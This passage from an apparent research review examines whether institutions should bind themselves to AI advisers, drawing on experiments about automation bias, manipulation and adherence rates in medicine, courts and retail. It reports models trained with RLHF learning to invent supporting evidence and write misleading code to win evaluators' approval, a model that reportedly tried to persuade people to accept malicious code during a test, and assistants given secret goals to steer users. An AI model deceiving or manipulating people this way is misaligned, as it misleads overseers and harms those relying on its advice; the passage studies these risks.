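In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates human judgments. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward was based either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. Another model wrote computer programs. They rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

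They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the outputs from after training, although barely more of those outputs were correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the more specific one. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by about 18 points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Wrong programs had become harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

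This weakens the case for relying on a doctor's freedom to decline. If she has three minutes per recommendation and approves 70% of the wrong ones, she stops 30% of them, but the hospital may believe she stops nearly all. It also weakens an argument for binding. In Dessein's model, an adviser stops slanting its messages once the decision maker promises to follow them. A language model that learned to be convincing during training will probably stay convincing after a hospital binds itself, because the promise doesn't retrain it. The hospital would then still get slanted advice, without a doctor to stop 30% of the wrong recommendations.

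This sort of persuasion has since appeared outside simulations. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, unprompted, tried to pass the test by persuading real people to accept malicious code.

### Do models favour AI when they advise?

A model might also raise the standing of AI through the content of its advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, although the questions didn't mention it. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

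Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence, not bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. Their other experiments compare the models' estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% and for closely matched jobs outside AI by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to the AI one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the real difference between the matched jobs was 2.7%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. Both kinds of error favoured AI in all 11 models.

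In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) studied a choice closer to delegation. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. Every model rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from each predictor, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human was the better one in half the trials, so an unbiased model would have chosen each about equally often. For predicting students' performance, the models chose the algorithm 70% of the time. For predicting heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and otherwise expressed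 no preference. Most of the models were more likely to identify the better predictor when it was the algorithm, and they often bet on the algorithm even when it had done worse.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with newer models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the pattern had changed. The newer models were much better at choosing the stronger predictor. They still favoured the algorithm slightly, but the effect was statistically borderline. Their stated trust in the algorithm and the human was close to equal on average, and they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older models had.

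A motive to gain authority is a poor explanation for these results. A student who takes a degree in AI doesn't give the model that suggested it any more control over her decisions. The algorithm in the betting task was an unnamed predictor, and the model gained nothing if that predictor won. In the 2024 trust ratings, the models gave lower ratings to an "LLM agent", a system like themselves, than to a plain algorithm. The models may have learned a preference for AI from text that is enthusiastic about it, or from training that teaches them to use software tools. To test for a motive to gain authority, researchers would have to vary what the adviser stands to gain. For example, they could ask it whether to extend its own contract and whether to extend an identical contract held by a rival, since a general preference for AI would favour both extensions.

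A model's bias toward AI products can matter even without a motive behind it. If a hospital has bound itself to follow the model's advice on which services to buy, the bias will lead it to hand more of its decisions to AI.

### Priorities that come with the system

Committing to follow an AI adviser also means following whatever priorities the vendor has trained into it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far users can change those priorities. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fits the vendors' published principles and another that serves a legitimate business aim. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or carry on and monitor. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders' interests,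 a financial crisis and competition from rivals.

The table shows the number of dilemmas in which each model mostly chose the option that fits the principles, and how often pressure reversed that majority.

| Model | Dilemmas with that default | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction and safety training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
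| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama versions share the same design, so the difference between them comes from the later training. Stronger defaults were harder to change. In the nine dilemmas where the trained Llama chose the same option at least 49 times out of 50, no kind of pressure reversed that choice. Neither commercial model reversed its default on physical safety or honesty.

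Park also asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Before the later training, the model ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. Afterwards, it ranked shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. The rankings were about as uneven as before, so the training had changed the model's priorities without making it neutral.

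Some of this rigidity can be useful. If a hospital's adviser keeps recommending a safety precaution after a manager mentions the budget, a commitment to follow the advice would protect patients from the manager dropping it. Park also pressed the models with only a sentence or two and used small versions of the commercial models, so a detailed written policy might move a larger model further. But when the hospital has good reasons to set different priorities from the vendor's, its doctors can correct for the difference only if they are still free to decline the advice. Park gives the hypothetical case of an organization that is legally required to allocate scarce medical resources on clinical criteria, but whose adviser won't endorse doing so because it was trained to avoid discrimination.

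Vendors can also change these priorities when they update a model, so a hospital that promises to follow "the system" is promising to follow later versions it has never tested. Park recommends repeating the tests after every update. He also conjectures, without data, that organizations may prefer to hand over the decisions their staff argue about most, because a fixed answer ends the argument. The staff could then lose practice at settling such disputes, which would make the commitment harder to end.

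### Telling a model that its advice is binding

None of these experiments compared a model's advice when it is told that an institution will carry out the advice automatically with the same model's advice when it is told that a person will review it. This would be the most direct test of how a commitment changes a trained model's advice. Researchers could give a model the same patient records twice and change only the sentence that says how its advice will be used.

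These experiments would need cases with known right answers, because the advice could change for several reasons. The model might stop adjusting its recommendations to please reviewers. It might recommend treatments with demanding second steps more often, as an honest adviser should under full adherence in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model. Or it might become more cautious because nobody would catch its mistakes, and that caution could make the advice better or worse.

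A null result would be hard to interpret, because a model might treat the sentence about automatic execution as part of a test. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The comparison would also show only how a finished model responds to a statement about its role. To learn what a commitment does during training, researchers would need to train copies of one language model under different adherence rates and then give them the same cases. That design would be closer to Langlois and Everitt's games.

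## Experiments on people who receive automated advice

A doctor's freedom to decline AI recommendations protects her patients only if she declines the bad ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved most of the wrong answers they saw from the trained question-answering model. In other experiments, some much older than language models, people often accepted bad advice and also rejected good advice. Optional advice is already close to binding when people accept nearly all of it, and an institution has a reason to make advice binding when people reject good advice.

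### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two types of error. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor enrols a patient whom the system flagged by mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, define the bias as using automated cues as a substitute for looking for information oneself, which covers both errors. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review defines it more simply as over-reliance on automation.

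Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the bias partly to people monitoring automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention.

Some of the clearest figures for experts come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in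 the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advice in the second set was wrong 30% of the time, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. If the averages in the table hold for that set, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. On those figures, most of them would have done better by copying.

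However, the researchers acknowledged a limitation, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging: the experiment included no readings without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared mammogram reading with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed 14 cancers in the set, and the median share of these that the readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the system. It had raised false alarms in another 14 cases,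 and the share of these women whom the readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

Eye-tracking in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) showed that readers searched the image slightly less when the AI system had missed a cancer, but their gaze did not change when its suggestions were right. Every reader worked without AI first, so a general drift towards calling back fewer women on the second reading could explain part of both results.

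False alarms from an AI may be more of a problem for less experienced readers of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers looking for bulging arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. The figure for very experienced readers did not change.

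Omission errors matter particularly when a hospital uses AI to choose patients for a care programme. A doctor who reviews the recommendations can remove a name, but this doesn't help the patients whom the system overlooked, because they aren't on the list.

Doctors also make these errors with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other doctors.

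If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered accuracy on those cases by about 29 percentage points. The doctors did not have to look at the advice, but about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

People might learn from experience which advisers to ignore, but they seem to need to see the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, which the researchers had told which answer to argue for. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them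 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two models as equally persuasive.

Participants' reliance also started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In Oberman's example, by contrast, reliance starts low and the adviser builds it up. If people generally begin by trusting AI, an adviser can keep its influence by avoiding the mistakes they can check, even if it makes others. A full commitment leaves no untreated patients for comparison, which makes mistakes harder to check, so a hospital's doctors would be poorly prepared to take the decisions back.

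### Rejecting good advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with an AI adviser that was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, so the adherence rate was about 0.7. They overrode wrong advice 39% of the time and correct advice 28% of the time, so their overrides were only loosely related to the adviser's mistakes. Richer displays of the advice did not help them distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

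These rates suggest when discretion is worth having. Suppose each decision has two options, so that overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, discretion gives more right answers than a binding commitment when

(share of wrong advice overridden) × (1 − *q*) > (share of right advice overridden) × *q*

With 39% and 28%, this is true only if *q* is below about 0.58. At the adviser's actual accuracy of 0.75, people would have been right about 64% of the time using their own discretion and 75% of the time under a binding commitment. A similar calculation for the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study gives a threshold of 0.72, so discretion is more useful when the person using it is very skilled.

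The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital would worry more about a missed cancer than about an unnecessary scan. It also assumes that people override the adviser at the same rates however accurate it is, although the participants who received feedback from Jones and colleagues did adjust their rates.

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use algorithms that would help them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference.

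A hospital could use this finding to get most of the consistency of a binding commitment without imposing one. Suppose it enrols everyone with a forecast risk above 60% and lets doctors adjust each forecast by up to five points. Doctors could then change the outcome only for patients with forecasts between 55% and 65%, but they might accept the system more readily. A vendor might also raise adherence without improving the advice, by allowing small adjustments that rarely change a decision.

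People may also follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches stereotypes about a group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In one of their Dutch experiments, participants did this with advice from both algorithms and human experts. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more careful.

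Selective adherence would fit the evidence that Kentucky judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants. It also means an overall adherence rate can be misleading. For example, if two groups are the same size, an overall rate of 70% could mean that officials follow 90% of recommendations for one group and 50% for the other. A binding commitment would remove that difference in adherence, but not any bias in the recommendations.

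People are warier when an adviser would act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people compare three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with family. Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none 12% of the time when they would consult the adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

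When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants most often picked an adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. For the new tasks, their preferences shifted towards an adviser that also recommended the decision their values favoured. An institution that behaved like this might choose a more agreeable adviser for work it planned to hand over than for a second opinion. But the tasks were hypothetical, and participants had no consistent favourite adviser for them.

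### Obeying a rule attributed to ChatGPT

People may follow an AI system even when they have no reason to think its advice is good. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested this online with 977 Americans. Each participant watched twenty 10-cent coins disappear, one per second, and could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 (although each participant's bonus depended on only one of several tasks, picked at random). Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty, and participants had to show that they understood the payoffs.

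The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the rest that another person had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% in the other group. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to other people, and their average trust in both was slightly below neutral. Those who felt closer to the source of the rule were more likely to say they would obey if others did.

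This suggests that presenting a recommendation as a rule can make people obey it regardless of its quality. If a hospital manager tells staff that the rule is to enrol everyone on the AI's list, many may comply even if nobody checks. However, all participants knew they were in an experiment and may have been obeying the researcher. The experiment also did not present the same instruction as advice, so it can't show how much the word "rule" increased compliance.

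### Advisers that push in one direction

Advice can be more influential when it gives people permission to do what pays. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more. Advice that encouraged lying increased lying, but advice that encouraged honesty did not increase honesty. The results were the same for human and AI advice, whether or not people were told which they were reading. The equivalent risk in a hospital would be an adviser that recommends discharging patients early when doing so benefits the ward's budget.

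An adviser can also lead people to act against their own interests. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to an assistant meant to help them, and others to one prompted to secretly steer them towards a harmful option.

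In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option about 61% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 28% or 36% of the time with the helpful one, depending on the part of the paper. In the emotional decisions, they did so 42% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't make it more effective. About 87% of the people who talked to the manipulative assistant without the list still described it as helpful.

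*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, which used real money. In them, 10,101 people in the US, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a Google model that had a secret goal. Some prompts told the model to use manipulative tactics, while others just gave it the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The model changed both what people believed and what they did, but its influence varied between topics and countries. The number of manipulative tactics it used did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a hospital that scanned its AI adviser's messages for such tactics could miss an effective attempt to influence its doctors.

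An adviser without a goal may have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the average donation did not differ significantly between the groups. It was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, though the study can't rule out a small effect.

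The AI also adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It endorsed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. People tended to rate advisers as less manipulative when they found them more agreeable.

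High ratings are therefore poor evidence that people follow an adviser. People's reports can also differ from what they do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but some of them may have planned to do the same thing anyway. If a hospital renewed whichever adviser its doctors rated highest, it might select for advisers that agree with the doctors but have little influence on their decisions.

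### Available influence and a motive to use it

Participants in all of these experiments could decline the advice without penalty. The table shows, for the main experiments, what participants lost by declining and whether the adviser had an objective.

| Experiment | What declining cost | The adviser's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Nothing | None, but researchers planted errors |
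| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Nothing | None, but researchers planted errors |
| Jones and colleagues | Nothing | To argue for an assigned answer |
| Suri and colleagues | Nothing, and it could earn $1.20 | None |
| Leib and colleagues | Up to £2.50 for refusing advice to lie | None, but its training texts came from people paid to influence the reader |
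| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | To steer people secretly to a harmful option |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Nothing | To steer people secretly to an assigned option |
| Maier and colleagues | Nothing | None |

These experiments measure how much an adviser could influence people who are free to decline its advice. The influence could be greater in a hospital where declining takes time or requires a written explanation, or smaller because doctors know their own patients and may answer for the results. Freedom to decline had some value even against the manipulative assistant. In about 39% of the financial decisions, people did not move to a harmful option, whereas an institution bound to follow the assistant would have taken the harmful option every time.

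The experiments do not show whether an AI system would seek this influence. Where an adviser pursued a goal, researchers had written that goal into its prompt. The model in the donation study had no such prompt, and its advice moved towards what people already wanted instead of staying with the answer it gave on its own. However, the study covered only one task, and the model gained nothing from the decision.

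The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to connecting influence with a motive, because training alone made their models more convincing. But the evaluators judged each answer separately, so the experiment could not show whether a model would give up approval on one answer to gain more influence over later ones.

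## Field studies of how often automated advice is followed

Researchers have measured how often judges, retail buyers and warehouse packers follow automated advice in their ordinary work. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, these people face the consequences of accepting or rejecting the advice. Their adherence rates range from about 29% to 94%, and the formal status of the advice explains only part of the variation.

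### Judges and risk scores

A 2011 law in Kentucky requires judges to consider a risk score, but not to follow it, when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared. *Man and machine* describes a similar decline in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found that an algorithm's sentencing recommendations had less effect over time. Judges in these courts seem to have relied less on the algorithms the longer they used them, unlike the driver in Oberman's example, who stops checking her directions.

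An explicit recommendation can change decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even where the predictions of risk did not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge can expect from certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

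An adherence rate does not show how much advice changed decisions, because people may have made the same decisions without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A score based on age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers calculated it for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't, a net change in only about one case in 18.

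Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's 62 judges could override the algorithm for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. The table shows how often decisions matched each type of recommendation in the two places.

| Court | Advice to release | Advice to detain or set cash bail | All advice |
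|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, judge did not see the advice | 85% | 43% | 70% |
| Dane County, judge saw the advice | 89% | 52% | 76% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 88% | 46% | 82% |

The judges were equally free to decline both types of advice, but they followed lenient advice far more often. The first row suggests that this is because judges release most defendants anyway, so they will usually agree with a recommendation to release. The advice had some influence in the mid-Atlantic city too. The release rate there fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

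How often people follow advice can also change while the rules stay the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little. The advice was no more binding than before, so the judges had probably become more worried about blame.

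Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work and observed eight jurisdictions, notes that pretrial officers can also override the assessments before a judge sees the case. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. A judge who agrees with the officer in such a case is following the officer's advice rather than the algorithm's.

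As of 2026, *Man and machine* finds frequent overrides in the courts, at most modest effects on decisions, and no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much. These results differ sharply from the experiments in which radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. One likely reason is that a bail score is a simple formula applied to facts already in the judge's file, whereas an AI system reading a mammogram may appear to have detected something the radiologist missed. If so, the court results are a poor guide to how officials would treat a more capable adviser.

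### Buyers, packers and price managers

Companies have tested automated advice on a much larger scale. At the car-parts retailer, a tool flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Merchants overrode 71% of its recommendations and kept those products on the shelves.

Workers in the Alibaba Group's warehouses in China receive instructions about which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that the workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that managers overrode the algorithm for about 7% of daily prices.

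| Setting | What the person receives | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car-parts retailer | A recommendation to drop a product | 29% |
| Dane County court | A recommendation on bail | 76% |
| Mid-Atlantic court | A recommendation on bail | 82% |
| Zalando | A price that applies unless a manager changes it | 93% |
| Alibaba | Packing instructions | 94% |

People follow defaults and instructions most often. But they follow ordinary recommendations anywhere from 29% to 82% of the time, so knowing that advice is optional is little help in predicting how often people will follow it.

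The rates also measure different things. The retailer's tool only recommended changes to what a store sold, so every recommendation went against a merchant's earlier decision. Zalando's algorithm prices almost everything, including thousands of products that no manager has a view on. Managers overrode 7% of its prices, but those prices accounted for about 15% of revenue, which suggests that managers stepped in on products that sold more. An institution that measures adherence by counting decisions could therefore miss where its staff use their discretion.

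Alibaba also changed its advice to raise adherence. Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box than the one prescribed, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower.

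The system gave workers advice they were more likely to accept, which looks like reliance-building. But the faster packing suggests that the advice was also better for workers who would not always follow it, as in the model by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. The adherence rate alone could not have shown whether the advice was better or only easier to accept.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

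The trial at the car-parts retailer comes close to a direct test of binding. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) explain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* that many firms let managers override such tools because the managers may know something the tool doesn't. To test this, they let merchants' overrides stand in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, where the tool's recommendations were in effect binding. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The 5.8% loss from overrides mentioned earlier comes from this comparison.

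On new products, however, where the tool lacked sales history, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The merchants could ask manufacturers, who learn early which parts are selling because car dealers buy replacement parts directly from them during the warranty period. The average result was negative because most of the products were older. This suggests a narrower commitment, in which the retailer follows the tool on older products and leaves new ones to the merchants.

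Zalando's results are less favourable to full binding. Its category managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm's data may not show, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets prices country by country. Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked for Zalando, first ran an experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked a random selection of the overrides that were rated as poor in a forecast of profit margins. Blocking them raised profits, and the overrides with the worst forecasts did the most harm.

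The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group, regardless of its predicted quality. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly. Overrides predicted to be good had been raising profits, so blocking them lost that benefit. Blocking those predicted to be poor again seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant in this smaller part of the sample. A company that can predict which overrides will be bad may therefore do better by blocking only those. But it has to trust its predictions, and if they miss a new trend, it will tend to block overrides from managers who have noticed it.

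Judges' overrides are harder to evaluate because a judge may override an algorithm for two reasons. She may think its risk estimate for the defendant is wrong, or she may want to release more or fewer people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many of the 80% ranked safest by the algorithm would have missed court or been rearrested.

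On average, the judges' choices raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

It would be useful to let only that 10% of judges override the algorithm, but they are hard to identify. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar experience and politics, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably who belonged to the group.

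The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

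These results are the best empirical argument for binding. Most of the overrides that researchers could evaluate in this city and at the retailer made things worse, even though the people who made them were experienced and had good reasons to get them right.

In Dane County, however, the algorithm did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to compare them without knowing how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Randomization partly solves this problem. Suppose two similar groups of 100 defendants contain the same unknown number who would offend if released, and the judge sets bail for 25 people in each group. If 15 of those released offend in the group without the score and 12 in the group with it, the score must have led the judge to set bail for three more would-be offenders and three fewer people who would have behaved well.

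In the real data, showing the judge the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for following the score automatically, but that was enough to show that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model. Its decisions were less accurate than the judge's and, like the score's, harsher.

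The results from Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well the algorithm ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the recommendations as issued, including the threshold for bail. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A court that bound itself to the score would adopt its threshold along with its ranking, so even a good ranking could lead to worse decisions. A court that likes the ranking should choose its own threshold before binding itself.

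### Losing the comparison cases

All of this evidence depends on cases where people declined the advice or researchers withheld it. There are no such cases for comparison when people fully commit to following the advice, and too few when they almost always follow it.

Suppose an adviser recommends extra care for 10,000 patients a year, and 20% of those who receive it return to hospital. Without it, 24% would return, but the hospital doesn't know this. If doctors follow 80% of the recommendations and skip patients at random, 2,000 patients don't get the extra care. Their return rate will probably be within two percentage points of 24%, so the hospital can see that the care helps.

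At an adherence rate of 99.5%, only 50 patients go without the recommended care. Their return rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 36%, so the hospital can't tell whether the care prevents returns, causes them or has no effect. If those 50 are patients who looked well to their doctors, and only 10% of them return, the care will appear to double a patient's risk of returning.

Angelova and colleagues faced this problem even with an override rate of 18%, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Without using how the court assigned cases, the share of judges they found to do worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They were able to narrow this range because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The defendants these judges released show how similar people would have behaved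 if a stricter judge hadn't detained them.

A binding commitment would remove this source of evidence, because every judge would make the same decision about defendants with the same score. Nobody with the highest score for new crimes would be released, and the court could never learn whether that score deserved detention. In the actual data, judges released many of these defendants against the algorithm's advice. They were 14.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested or miss court than the low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with its advice. These overrides may often have been mistakes, but they also provided some of the best evidence that the algorithm was right. (A hold-out produces such cases deliberately.)

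Letting people overrule advice does not guarantee that they will learn how accurate it is, either. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor sees whether a machine was right only if she acts, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a rational doctor may then never learn the machine's accuracy and may keep overruling it indefinitely. Useful comparisons need cases in which someone observes what happens after a decision, and neither commitment nor discretion guarantees such cases.

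### Forecasts that stay accurate while doing harm

Checking whether the adviser's forecasts come true can mislead a hospital that has no comparison cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients after a hospital adopts it and still separate those who do well from those who do badly. Developers often measure a model's accuracy by how well it separates these two groups.

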